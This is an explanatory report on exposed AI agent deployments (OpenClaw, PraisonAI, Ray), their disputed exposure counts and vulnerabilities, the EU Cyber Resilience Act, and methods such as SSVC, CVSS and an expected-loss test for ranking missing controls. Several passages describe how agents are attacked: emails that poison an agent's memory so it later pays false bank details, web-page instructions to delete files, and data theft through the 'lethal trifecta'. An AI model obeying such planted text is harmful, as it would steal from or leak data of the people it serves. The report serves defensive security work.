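In the first three months of 2026, estimates of the number of OpenClaw installations on the public internet differed by a factor of more than 20. The table compares figures from Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype*, Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026), VentureBeat, CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) and ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios article. Censys and SecurityScorecard scan the internet and sell security data.

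| Date in 2026 | Count | Source | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Web pages with either of OpenClaw's two earlier names in the title |
| 9 February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard | Matches for the icon on OpenClaw's control page |
| 12 February | More than 135,000 | Constantinescu, citing SecurityScorecard | "Instances", with no separate method published |
| 24 March | Almost 500,000 | VentureBeat, from a Censys search | Unpublished query |
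| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts, from a Censys search | OpenClaw on four ports, in scans no more than two days old |
| October | More than 54,000 | ClawBeat, citing Censys | Exposed control panels |

The figure of 135,000 exposed OpenClaw instances seems to come from a live dashboard. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 28,663 unique addresses when SecurityScorecard released its research on 9 February. SecurityScorecard's dashboard updates every 15 minutes, and *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* gave the larger number "as of this writing". Constantinescu describes a sharp jump from counts published the same day. Owners are unlikely to have put almost 100,000 more copies online within a day, so a change in how the dashboard counted them seems a better explanation.

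Some figures in SecurityScorecard's report are also hard to reconcile. A later version of its summary gives 42,900 unique addresses, but its account of the icon search gives 4,574 after removing duplicates from more than 40,000 matches. The report's breakdown of those 4,574 addresses by hosting company adds up to 7,122. Some installations were probably counted more than once, so the number of "instances" is not a reliable count of owners or even of machines.

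The half-million figure has a weaker basis. Etay Maor of Cato Networks, a security company, ran a Censys search during an interview with VentureBeat and read out "almost half a million", up from 230,000 a week earlier. The article does not give the query. One week after the interview, CyberDesserts searched Censys data and found about an eighth as many. Maor's search may have included old records, or pages that only mentioned OpenClaw. Censys' own total for October also suggests that the half-million figure is too high, since ClawBeat puts that total at nearly 268,000 systems across 44 AI products.

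The CyberDesserts figure is better documented but could be too low. It covers only four ports, so it would miss a gateway behind a proxy on the standard web port. CyberDesserts also infers that exposure fell by 53% after February, but it does so by comparing one company's doubtful peak with another company's data. It is safer to conclude that more than 50,000 control panels were still reachable in October.

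The population behind each count also changes quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of public MCP servers, found that 41.6% disappeared between scans about 72 hours apart. A count accumulated over a longer period will therefore include many installations that have already gone. Cruz's count of more than 30,000, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, covers 13 days.

### Reachable and exploitable installations

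A scanner can identify OpenClaw from its login page without being able to log in. Censys found that most of the installations it saw required a token. Some of the others may have had no protection, but Censys gives no number for them.

SecurityScorecard flagged 15,200 installations as vulnerable to a takeover of the host machine. It based its warning on three known flaws that OpenClaw had patched on 29 January. The best known let an attacker steal the login token through the owner's browser, but only if the owner opened a malicious link. Another required a specially crafted project path in the macOS app. An old version is good evidence that the owner hasn't installed a patch, but it doesn't show that a stranger could take over the machine just by connecting to it.

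Poor updating was still a problem. Of the 23,505 control pages whose titles SecurityScorecard could read, 78% had one of the project's two earlier names, so those installations probably predated the January patches. They may also have had weaker login rules. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), an independent check of OpenClaw's code, notes that the maintainers tightened the login requirement for non-local addresses on 26 January. It also disputes SecurityScorecard's claim that OpenClaw listens on every network "out of the box", having found that a normal installation used localhost and that the Docker configuration opened the agent to the local network.

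People scan the internet for exposed agents, so an owner should assume that strangers will find theirs. CyberDesserts cites data from GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, showing that 9,993 addresses probed OpenClaw's usual port on 31 March. GreyNoise classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other software also uses that port, so some of the addresses may not have been looking for OpenClaw. A decoy system at the SANS Internet Storm Center recorded 52 requests looking for OpenClaw and other AI tools between 10 March and 13 April.

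The value of a compromised agent is clearer than how attackers usually gain access to one. In February, a seller on a criminal forum asked $25,000 for access to a British chief executive's computer, according to VentureBeat. The main attraction was the executive's OpenClaw assistant, which held conversations, access keys and a company database. VentureBeat doesn't report how the seller got in, so the case doesn't show that an exposed gateway was to blame.

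Moving a gateway back to localhost is usually the right first step and removes it from these counts, but the agent will still read hostile text.

### PraisonAI's missing login

PraisonAI, an open-source framework for running teams of agents, included an older web server with authentication switched off in the code. According to OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, the function that should have checked for a token approved every request when authentication was disabled. The server listened on every network interface when started directly.

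Without logging in, a stranger could send one request to get the name of the agents' configuration file and a list of the agents, and another to run the workflow that the owner had configured. The server ignored the text of the stranger's message, so the stranger could not run arbitrary commands. The damage depended on the workflow, which could send messages, change files or cost money. If a run cost $0.50 in model fees, a script that started one every second would cost the owner $1,800 an hour.

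The advisory lists versions 2.5.6 to 4.6.33 as affected and scores the flaw 7.3 out of 10. A newer command in the same project was safer because it listened on localhost and supported an access key. However, the sample configuration for deploying a server used the 0.0.0.0 address with authentication off, so an owner who copied it would have exposed the agent.

GitHub published its advisory at 13:56 UTC on 11 May 2026. *CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026) reports that monitoring systems run by Sysdig, a cloud security company, recorded a general search for exposed files and login pages from one address starting at 17:32. At 17:40, three hours and 44 minutes after the advisory, a scanner at the same address identifying itself as "CVE-Detector/1.0" requested the list of agents without a token.

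Attackers had more notice than this suggests. OSV's *CVE-2026-44338* (2026) dates the public CVE record to 8 May, about 76 hours before the targeted request. Sysdig's figure is correct for the GitHub advisory, but it doesn't measure the time from first disclosure to first attempt. Other systems could have received earlier requests that Sysdig never saw.

The scanner bypassed the login and received the agent list. It never sent the request that would have run a workflow, and Clark reports no resulting damage. Clark interprets the visit as a check to mark the machine for a later attack, which is plausible, though nobody has identified who ran the scanner. The incident shows that someone quickly tested the flaw, but it doesn't show that anyone used it to steal data or run up a bill.

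Owners might have had trouble noticing an attack. Clark points out that a successful request without a token would look the same as a legitimate one in the application's logs. The lack of complaints before May is therefore weak evidence that nobody had exploited the gap.

PraisonAI version 4.6.34 fixed the server in the advisory, but the same default remained elsewhere. Rapid7 describes a deployment tool that kept generating servers with authentication off until version 4.6.40. In June, GitLab's *GHSA-x8cv-xmq7-p8xp* (2026) described a third case, a documented way of launching agents that accepted requests with no token or an obviously wrong one. The maintainers could have found all three without an exploit by searching the code for every place that started a server, then checking its address and authentication setting.

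### Ray's trusted network

A similar but longer dispute had already arisen over Ray, an open-source framework for spreading computing work, such as training AI models, across many machines. Ray's job service runs code submitted to it and originally required no login. In 2023, security researchers reported this as a critical vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed the classification, arguing that Ray was meant to run users' code and that operators were supposed to keep it on a trusted network. But Anyscale said it intended to add authentication later as defence in depth.

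The security company Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had been exploiting exposed Ray clusters since September 2023. They had compromised hundreds of clusters, installed software to mine cryptocurrency and gained access to passwords and cloud credentials. Oligo also found that some security scanners omitted the flaw because of the "disputed" label. Operators who relied on those scanners may not have known that Ray lacked a login or that their cluster was public. After the report, Anyscale released a tool to check whether a cluster's ports were open.

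In November 2025, Oligo described a second campaign, in which attackers exploited the same lack of a login to build a mining network that spread from one Ray cluster to another. Ray 2.52, released that month, added optional token authentication, which operators had to switch on. By March 2024 it was already clear that many operators did not isolate their clusters, and from then on the case for building a login was strong, even if Anyscale continued to reject the word "vulnerability". Anyscale's original argument was coherent, and these attackers could not reach a cluster on a properly isolated network.

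### Whether developers should answer for unsupported deployments

Developers have good reasons to limit their responsibility. They don't control a customer's firewall, proxy or cloud account, and no default can prevent every mistake. Adding a login can break scripts that have worked for years, and a large computing cluster may then need a way to distribute and replace tokens on every machine. If a small volunteer project treated every unsafe installation as a bug, it would have less time to fix flaws in the supported setup. OpenClaw excludes unsupported uses from vulnerability reports partly for this reason.

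A developer can change a default once, while tens of thousands of owners would each have to discover the danger and fix it. Many of them don't know that 0.0.0.0 makes the agent listen on every network interface. Exposure may also affect people who had no part in setting up the agent, such as customers whose records it can read. Public scans have found thousands of exposed installations, so the developer can no longer treat exposure as a rare mistake.

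Responsibility should depend on what the developer supplied. PraisonAI's maintainers should answer for a server that listened on every network without a login, particularly since their sample configuration recommended this setup. OpenClaw's maintainers are less responsible if an owner deliberately exposes an up-to-date gateway to the internet and chooses a weak password, because the software required a login and the documentation warned against exposure. They would still be responsible for a container default that let strangers past the login. Ray's maintainers fall in between, because the documentation clearly said to use trusted networks but the software didn't enforce this.

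A developer can make public deployment less dangerous without having to maintain a secure public service. The software can refuse to start on a non-local address without a token, which provides most of the benefit and barely affects people who use it on one computer. An operator who has another login in front of the software can explicitly turn the check off.

The problem extends beyond these three projects. *Exposed by Design* found no OAuth login layer on 91.8% of the public MCP servers it audited. Some of those servers may have used another form of login, such as an access key. But the study also found 687 tools that could run shell commands without any access control, and a missing login on those is hard to dismiss as theoretical.

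### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. Where a product's risk assessment shows these requirements are relevant, the manufacturer must supply it with a secure default configuration, protect it from unauthorised access and limit its attack surface (all the points where an attacker could try to get in), including its external interfaces.

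These duties do not depend on a known exploit. The Act separately requires manufacturers to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, so a company could meet that requirement and still violate the one on defaults. An agent that listened on every network without requiring a login would be difficult to justify under the Act, even if nobody had attacked it. The rule on defaults has an exception for products tailor-made for a business customer, if both sides agree to it.

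The Act requires a manufacturer's risk assessment to cover reasonably foreseeable use as well as the intended purpose, so calling a deployment unsupported would not be enough to exclude it. After the scans of early 2026, a company selling a product based on OpenClaw could hardly argue that public exposure was unforeseeable. The company would also have to warn users about foreseeable misuse that could create significant risks. However, the Act does not make the manufacturer responsible for every firewall setting a customer chooses.

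The regulation sets these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act entered into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours |
| 11 December 2027 | The main product requirements apply, including those on secure defaults and attack surface |

The main requirements apply to products placed on the market before December 2027 only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. The reporting duty covers older products too. Breaking the main product requirements can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

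A company that sells an open-source product has the duties of a manufacturer. If it builds on free components, it must also take reasonable care that they don't compromise the security of what it sells. These duties don't apply to a volunteer who publishes free software without a commercial purpose, or to someone who only contributes code to another project.

The Act creates a lighter category for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and meet some reporting duties. They are exempt from the requirement for secure defaults, and authorities can't fine them under the Act. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw began moving to a foundation in February 2026. That foundation might qualify as a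 steward, depending on its legal form and how it supports the project.

Even after December 2027, a free agent framework could legally ship with login turned off by default, but a company that put the same framework into a paid product would have to secure that default itself.

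## Ranking the same missing controls for three deployments

The Cyber Resilience Act sets minimum duties, but it doesn't help a developer decide which of several missing controls to add first. Security teams have methods for ranking vulnerabilities, and a reviewer could try them on the imaginary email agent from the first section. That agent saves notes to memory without checking them and has no PII filter or usage limit. The methods cover some of the relevant facts but work poorly on gaps that nobody has exploited. An estimate of expected loss suits such gaps better, if the developer can put rough numbers on them.

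### The SSVC decision tree

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses decision trees that lead to an action instead of a score. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, publishes separate trees for people who run software and people who make it. The tree for people who run software, given in *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*, has four decision points.

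| Decision point | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | None, public proof of concept, or active |
| System exposure | Small (a local program or tightly controlled network), controlled, or open (the internet) |
| Automatable | Yes, if attackers can reliably automate every step from finding targets to exploiting them; otherwise no |
| Human impact | Low to very high, based on harm to people and to the organisation's essential work |

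The answers lead to one of four actions: defer, scheduled (act during regular maintenance), out-of-cycle (act at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary) or immediate (pause normal operations if necessary). CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* explains that defer means "do not act at present" and suggests resolving deferred vulnerabilities within perhaps 90 days.

For each answer about exploitation, there are 24 combinations of the other three. The table counts how many lead to each action.

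| Exploitation | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Public proof of concept | 2 | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Active | 0 | 6 | 15 | 3 |

A lack of known exploitation lowers the urgency, but most combinations still call for a scheduled fix. Four of the five combinations that allow deferral have low impact. An out-of-cycle fix is needed only when impact is very high, exposure is open and criminals can automate the attack.

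CERT/CC counts a well-known method of exploitation as a public proof of concept, so "public proof of concept" is a better answer than "none" for two of the three findings, even if the reviewer knows of no attack on this particular agent. Researchers have published many ways to poison an agent's memory, and flooding a service with requests is an old technique. "None" fits the missing PII filter because nobody attacks it directly. CISA advises assessors to record when they gave each answer, because the state of exploitation often changes.

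The next table applies the tree to the email agent. It assumes low impact for a single user and medium impact in the other deployments, where a leak or outage could seriously harm other people or stop essential work.

| Finding | Single-user local | Shared service | Public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked memory writes | Defer or scheduled | Scheduled | Scheduled |
| No PII filter | Defer | Scheduled | Scheduled |
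| No usage limit | Defer | Scheduled | Scheduled |

The uncertain cell depends on how the reviewer describes the local agent's exposure and whether they consider the attack automatable. "Open" and "automatable" are the more accurate answers, because anyone who knows the owner's address can send the agent an email, and a criminal can send the same email to thousands of people. Those answers give "scheduled". A reviewer who answers "small" because the program runs on one computer, and who also considers the attack hard to automate, gets "defer".

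The tree gives the same result for all six cells in the last two columns, so an operator can't use it to decide which control to build first. The results differ only when the stakes are higher. For example, if the shared service held health records and let anyone sign up, the high impact and open exposure would make the memory finding out-of-cycle, while the PII filter would remain scheduled.

Moving the exposed agent's control interface back to localhost, or putting a reliable firewall in front of it, reduces the exposure for all three findings. CERT/CC accepts that this can lower the priority enough that no further action is necessary, but warns that a firewall rule works only until someone changes it.

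The US government's version, CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, is less useful for comparing deployments. Its five inputs include the technical impact and whether attackers can automate the attack, but not the system's exposure.

Maintainers use a different decision tree. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation* combines automation with "value density" (roughly, how much an attacker gains from each compromised system), then adds technical impact and public safety. With no known exploitation, only one of the 12 combinations leads to "defer", while five lead to "scheduled" and six to "out-of-cycle". However, five of those six involve significant harm to public safety.

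Suppose a maintainer answers "none" for exploitation of unchecked memory in a local agent. Attackers can automate the poisoned emails, but each victim is worth little, the attacker gains only partial control and public safety is not at risk. The result is "scheduled". An individual owner who also answers "none" might reasonably defer. Both can be right, because the maintainer is deciding for every user at once.

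### Environmental metrics in CVSS 4.0

A published CVSS score usually doesn't account for the deployment. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the vendor normally supplies the base metrics, which assume a reasonable worst case across all installations. Whoever runs the software is supposed to add threat metrics, which describe known attacks, and environmental metrics, which describe the particular installation. NIST assesses only the base metrics in the US National Vulnerability Database, so a developer who copies a score from there has to add the other two.

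Environmental metrics are either security requirements or modified base metrics. The operator sets each security requirement to low, medium or high, depending on how much a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would matter to them. Modified base metrics let the operator replace the vendor's general values with local ones. For example, if a system is on an isolated network, the operator can change the attack vector from "network" to "adjacent", which lowers the score. The table gives plausible settings for the email agent.

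| Metric | Single-user local | Shared service | Public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector for a poisoned email | Network | Network | Network |
| Attack vector for a flood of requests | Local | Network | Network |
| Privileges needed for a flood | Low | Low, or none if strangers can create accounts | None without a login |
| Confidentiality requirement | Medium | High | Medium or high |
| Availability requirement | Low | High | Low or medium |

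These settings distinguish a flood from a poisoned email. An owner who changed every attack vector to "local" because the agent listens on localhost would underrate the memory finding.

The CVSS threat metric for exploit maturity has an "unreported" setting for cases with no known attack and no public exploit code. Selecting it lowers the score. If the operator leaves the metric blank, CVSS calculates the score as if attacks were already happening. It also defaults to high security requirements, so an unadjusted score will often be too high for a hobbyist's agent.

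FIRST places the number of affected customers, the money lost and regulatory requirements outside the scope of CVSS, though these are among the facts that matter most to a shared service. A flaw can therefore get the same score in a service with 50 customers as in one with 50,000, and the operator has to account for the difference separately.

### Why neither method suits absent controls

In *The Common Configuration Scoring System (CCSS)*, Scarfone and Mell (2010) divide vulnerabilities into software flaws, insecure settings and misuse of features, and describe a separate scoring system for each. CVSS, which most people use today, was the system for software flaws, and they explain that it was originally meant to help organisations decide which patches to install first. Unchecked memory is closest to feature misuse, which happens when designers make an assumption about trust that an attacker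 can break. Here, the developer assumed that anything the agent had stored was safe to use later.

Scarfone and Mell also show why a vulnerability score isn't enough to decide whether to add a control. The score measures the harm from a missing account lockout but leaves out the harm a lockout can cause. Locking an account after one wrong password gives the best protection against guessing, but it also locks out users who mistype and lets an attacker lock people out on purpose.

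SSVC has a similar limitation. Operators use it to decide on a fix for one installed product, and they can't install a control that nobody has written. In its guidance on scope, CERT/CC defines vulnerabilities to include violations of security policy. It tells assessors to ignore effects that are "merely possible" but to consider credible ones, because effects become relevant long before they are certain.

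A reviewer can get around this by inventing a specific attack and scoring that. For unchecked memory, the attack could be an email that plants false bank details for a supplier, which the agent later uses to pay an invoice. The score then depends on the attack chosen, and two reviewers could choose very different ones. The PII filter is the hardest to score this way, because its value depends on some other failure exposing the data.

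OWASP's AISVS 1.0, a set of testable security requirements for AI systems, deals with missing controls more directly. A reviewer can use it to show that a control is missing, but still has to decide how much that matters.

### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP's similarly named AIVSS, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System, tries to adapt CVSS to agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current draft on 19 March 2026, and Spektion, a security vendor, reports that it was still at version 0.8 in the middle of the year. OWASP calculates the score in two steps:

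uplift = (10 − CVSS base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds up scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, tools and long-term memory. The threat multiplier is 1.00 for a vulnerability under attack, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed instructions exist and 0.50 if no exploit is known. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because many attacks on agents are plain text and need little preparation. The mitigation factor ranges from 1.00 with weak protection to 0.67 with strong, tested protection.

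In OWASP's memory example, an employee with high privileges poisons the database that a public relations agent relies on. The CVSS score is 5.8 and the factor sum is 7.5, so the uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.06, and the final score is 8.9. With no known exploit, the uplift would be 1.58 and the final score 7.4. Both final scores count as "high". The exploit multiplier affects only the uplift, so a lack of known exploits cannot push the final score below the CVSS score.

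The uplift also removes much of the difference between findings' scores. OWASP's first seven worked examples start with CVSS scores between 5.8 and 9.4 and finish between 8.9 and 10.0. Six of them end up rated "critical", and OWASP tells users to treat scores within the same band as equivalent. A developer with seven such findings would learn little from these scores about which to fix first.

AIVSS isn't much better at separating the three deployments. Its ten factors describe what the agent can do, not how many people it serves or who can reach it, so the email agent would get almost the same factor sum in all three. The identity factor is an exception, since it rises if an agent can cross the boundaries between customers. Most of the remaining difference must come from the CVSS score, and a missing control with no established vulnerability doesn't have one. OWASP is drafting a companion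 method based on SSVC, which may suit these cases better.

OWASP's advice on interpreting the score is more useful than the score itself. If the CVSS score is low but the uplift is large, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for example by reducing its autonomy, removing tools or keeping memories for less time. This advice applies to the email agent even if nobody can calculate its score.

### An expected-loss test

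A developer can compare the cost of a control with the loss it should prevent, without first deciding whether the gap is a vulnerability. The developer should act if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*

where *p* is the yearly chance of a relevant attack, *L* is the loss from one attack, *r* is the share of that loss the control would prevent and *c* is its yearly cost. Rearranging this gives the break-even chance, *c* ÷ (*r* × *L*). The developer then needs to judge only whether the real chance is above or below that figure, which is often easier than estimating it exactly.

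Suppose a memory filter costs $4,000 a year to build and maintain and prevents half of the loss. All the figures in this example are assumptions.

| Who decides | Total at stake | Yearly cost | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of one local agent | $5,000 | $4,000 | 160% |
| Operator of a shared service | $2 million | $4,000 | 0.4% |
| Maintainer with 50,000 local users | $5,000 each, $250 million in total | $4,000 | 0.0032% |
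| The same maintainer, if the filter also costs each user $2 a year | $5,000 each, $250 million in total | $104,000 | 0.083% |

The filter isn't worth building for the single owner, because it would cost $4,000 and save only $2,500 even if an attack were certain every year. The shared service should build it if the chance of an attack is above one in 250.

For the maintainer, *p* is each user's yearly chance of an attack. At 0.0032%, 50,000 users would expect 1.6 attacks a year in total, which is enough to justify $4,000 of work. The owner and the maintainer have the same gap in the same agent, but the maintainer can spread the cost over all users. This calculation includes users' losses as if they were the maintainer's own. An unpaid volunteer receives none of the savings, which helps explain why such controls often aren't built.

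Small burdens on users change the result substantially. If a user's time is worth $30 an hour, one 20-second confirmation a month costs $2 a year and raises the break-even point from 1.6 attacks a year to about 42. A ten-second prompt every day would cost each user about $30 a year and raise the break-even chance to 1.2%, or around 600 attacks a year. A maintainer should therefore spend more effort on making a control unobtrusive than on making it quick to write.

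An average loss can also look small even when it includes a loss that the operator couldn't survive. A company with $1 million in the bank might sensibly pay for the filter even if the chance of a $2 million loss were only 0.2%, much as people buy insurance that costs more than their expected claims.

### What a lack of incidents shows

Developers often estimate *p* from the fact that nothing has happened yet. If attacks occur independently at a yearly rate λ for each installation, the chance of seeing none in *n* installation-years is e^(−λ*n*). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the silence at 95% confidence:

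λ = 3.0 ÷ *n*

With no incidents in 500 installation-years, the upper limit on the chance of an incident is about 0.6% a year. That is above the shared service's break-even chance of 0.4%, so rejecting the filter would take about 750 installation-years without an incident.

The shared service has the most to lose, and its own record also provides evidence most slowly. It adds only one installation-year each year, so after ten years without an incident the rate could still be as high as 0.3 a year. For a maintainer with 50,000 users, one year without an incident would lower the upper limit on the annual rate per installation to 0.006%. That is well below the 0.083% at which a filter with a small burden on users becomes worthwhile.

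But this assumes that someone would have noticed and reported every incident. If people notice and report only a fraction *d* of them, the limit becomes 3.0 ÷ (*n* × *d*). If that fraction is one in 20 for memory attacks, the maintainer's limit rises to 0.12%, and a year without reported incidents is no longer enough to rule out the filter. For the 500 installation-years, the limit rises to 12%.

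The fraction is probably low for poisoned memory and much higher for missing usage limits. An operator who has never seen a suspicious bill therefore has fairly good evidence that costs have not run away, but never noticing a false memory is very weak evidence that memory has not been poisoned. Better logging can improve the evidence without adding the missing control, and it may be the best use of the first week for a developer close to the break-even point.

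### How cheaper attacks change the estimate

The absence of past attacks is also weaker evidence of future safety when attacks get cheaper. Suppose a criminal expects to gain $300 from a compromised personal agent and succeeds once in ten attempts. Each attempt is worth $30 on average, so the criminal won't try if it takes $200 of skilled work but will if it costs $5. If the cost falls this way, the yearly chance of an attack can rise sharply even though the agent hasn't changed.

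A developer can allow for this by asking how much the estimate would have to rise to change the decision. If the operator of the shared service believes the chance of attack is 0.2%, doubling it would reach the break-even point, so the operator should probably build the filter now. For the single owner, the filter wouldn't be worth building even if an attack were certain, so that owner needs a cheaper control.

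### The case for deferral

Every control needs maintenance. Someone has to update a filter when the memory format changes, investigate its failures and explain it to new developers. A small project that spends a month adding missing controls may leave a demonstrated flaw unfixed in the meantime. If it waited, it could also learn what attackers do and perhaps use a better tool that someone else releases.

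False alarms and interruptions also belong in *c*. In the memory experiments, some detectors flagged more than two-fifths of harmless security-related text. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for developers of advanced AI, warns that users who see too many approval requests may grow fatigued and click through them, which creates an illusion of oversight. An extra prompt can then make the agent less safe if it trains people to approve a request they should have examined.

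Uniform controls have a more basic weakness. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (March 2026), Siu, He and colleagues argue that whether an action is secure depends on its context. The instruction "delete this file" is legitimate if the owner gave it during a clean-up, but an attack if it came from a web page. Their framework requires four properties to hold at the same time.

| Property | What it requires | How it applies to the email agent |
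|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The agent pursues a goal that the user authorised | Sorting mail, not promoting a supplier |
| Action alignment | Each action serves that goal | No payment while summarising an invoice |
| Source authorisation | Instructions come from someone entitled to give them | The owner, not the sender of an email |
| Data isolation | Information moves only where permissions allow | One customer's notes never reach another |

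A filter that blocks certain phrases everywhere doesn't directly check any of the four properties, so it will stop some legitimate work and miss some attacks. That is a good reason to defer a crude filter but a weaker reason to do nothing, because checking the properties themselves requires knowing which input caused each action, and nobody can yet determine that reliably. A crude control that prevents half the loss can still pass the expected-loss test.

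The framework also shows why deployments need different controls. Isolating each customer's data is a central problem for a shared service but doesn't arise for an agent with one owner. Source authorisation matters for both. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, similarly observe that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

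Adding a layer can also provide less protection than expected. If two filters each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 100 gets past both, but if they miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through, as it would with a single filter. Two language models checking the same text may well miss the same attacks. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that single-purpose defences rarely combine well. In the expected-loss test, *r* should therefore be the share of the remaining loss that the new layer prevents, which could be close to zero for a second filter and much higher for a limit on payments.

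Frontier Model Forum likewise advises against relying on detection alone and favours fixed limits that the model can't override. It describes a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders, which together let an agent steal data for an attacker. The email agent has all three. If its developer allows outgoing mail only to approved recipients, the most damaging use of a poisoned memory becomes much harder, and deferring the memory filter becomes more reasonable. The restriction also makes the agent less useful, for example when the owner wants to write to someone new.

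Developers shouldn't use bug bounty rules to decide which controls to build, although those rules often seem to support deferral too. Many programmes reject reports of missing best practices, such as an absent rate limit or web header, unless the reporter demonstrates an impact. This is sensible for deciding whom to pay, because a scanner can list 100 missing controls in minutes and a programme that paid for each would attract little else. But an outside reporter may be unable to show facts that the operator already knows, such as how many customers' records the agent's memory holds or how much the agent can spend.

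Deferring a control also depends on being able to add it quickly later. Someone tested PraisonAI's missing login within hours of the advisory, so a control that takes three weeks to build can't wait for the first exploit. If an agent saves memories for a year without recording their sources, its developer can't reliably add the sources later, when ranking by source becomes urgent. Recording each memory's source takes little work and is worth doing immediately, even if the filter is deferred.

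### An order for each deployment

The possible responses to the three findings vary in cost, and their break-even chances differ widely. The figures below are again assumptions, which developers should replace with their own.

| Deployment | Control | Yearly cost | Loss from one incident | Share prevented | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user | Daily spending cap of $20 | $50 | $480 | 96% | 11% |
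| One user | Approval before the agent pays or writes to someone new | $100 | $5,000 | 50% | 4% |
| Shared service | Usage caps for each customer | $4,000 | $20,000 | 80% | 25% |
| Shared service | Memory checks | $4,000 | $2 million | 50% | 0.4% |
| Shared service | Masking secrets in stored text | $4,000 | $500,000 | 50% | 1.6% |
| Shared service | Masking names and addresses as well | $100,000 more | $500,000 | 50% | 40% |

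The ranking also depends on how common each incident is, so a control with a low break-even chance doesn't automatically come first. The single owner should probably start with the spending cap, which takes minutes to set and limits a loss that an ordinary programming mistake can cause without an attacker. Approval for payments and new recipients comes next, as a cheap substitute for the $4,000 memory filter. A general PII filter can wait indefinitely, although an owner who uses a remote model should keep access keys out of what the agent sends.

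Usage caps have a high break-even chance on the shared service, but a service with free accounts can expect a flood or a runaway loop in most years, so the caps belong near the top with memory checks and masking secrets. The operator can defer masking names, since it costs far more and would have to prevent a major leak every few years to pay for itself. This order assumes that the service already separates its customers' data. If it doesn't, separating that data comes before all three findings.

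An owner who has accidentally exposed a personal agent should first restore the localhost setting or add a login, then follow the order for one user. Operators of agents that have to stay public, such as a chatbot on a company's website, should treat visitors like the customers of a shared service. They should also cap total spending, because a visitor who doesn't log in can get a new allowance by returning from a different address.
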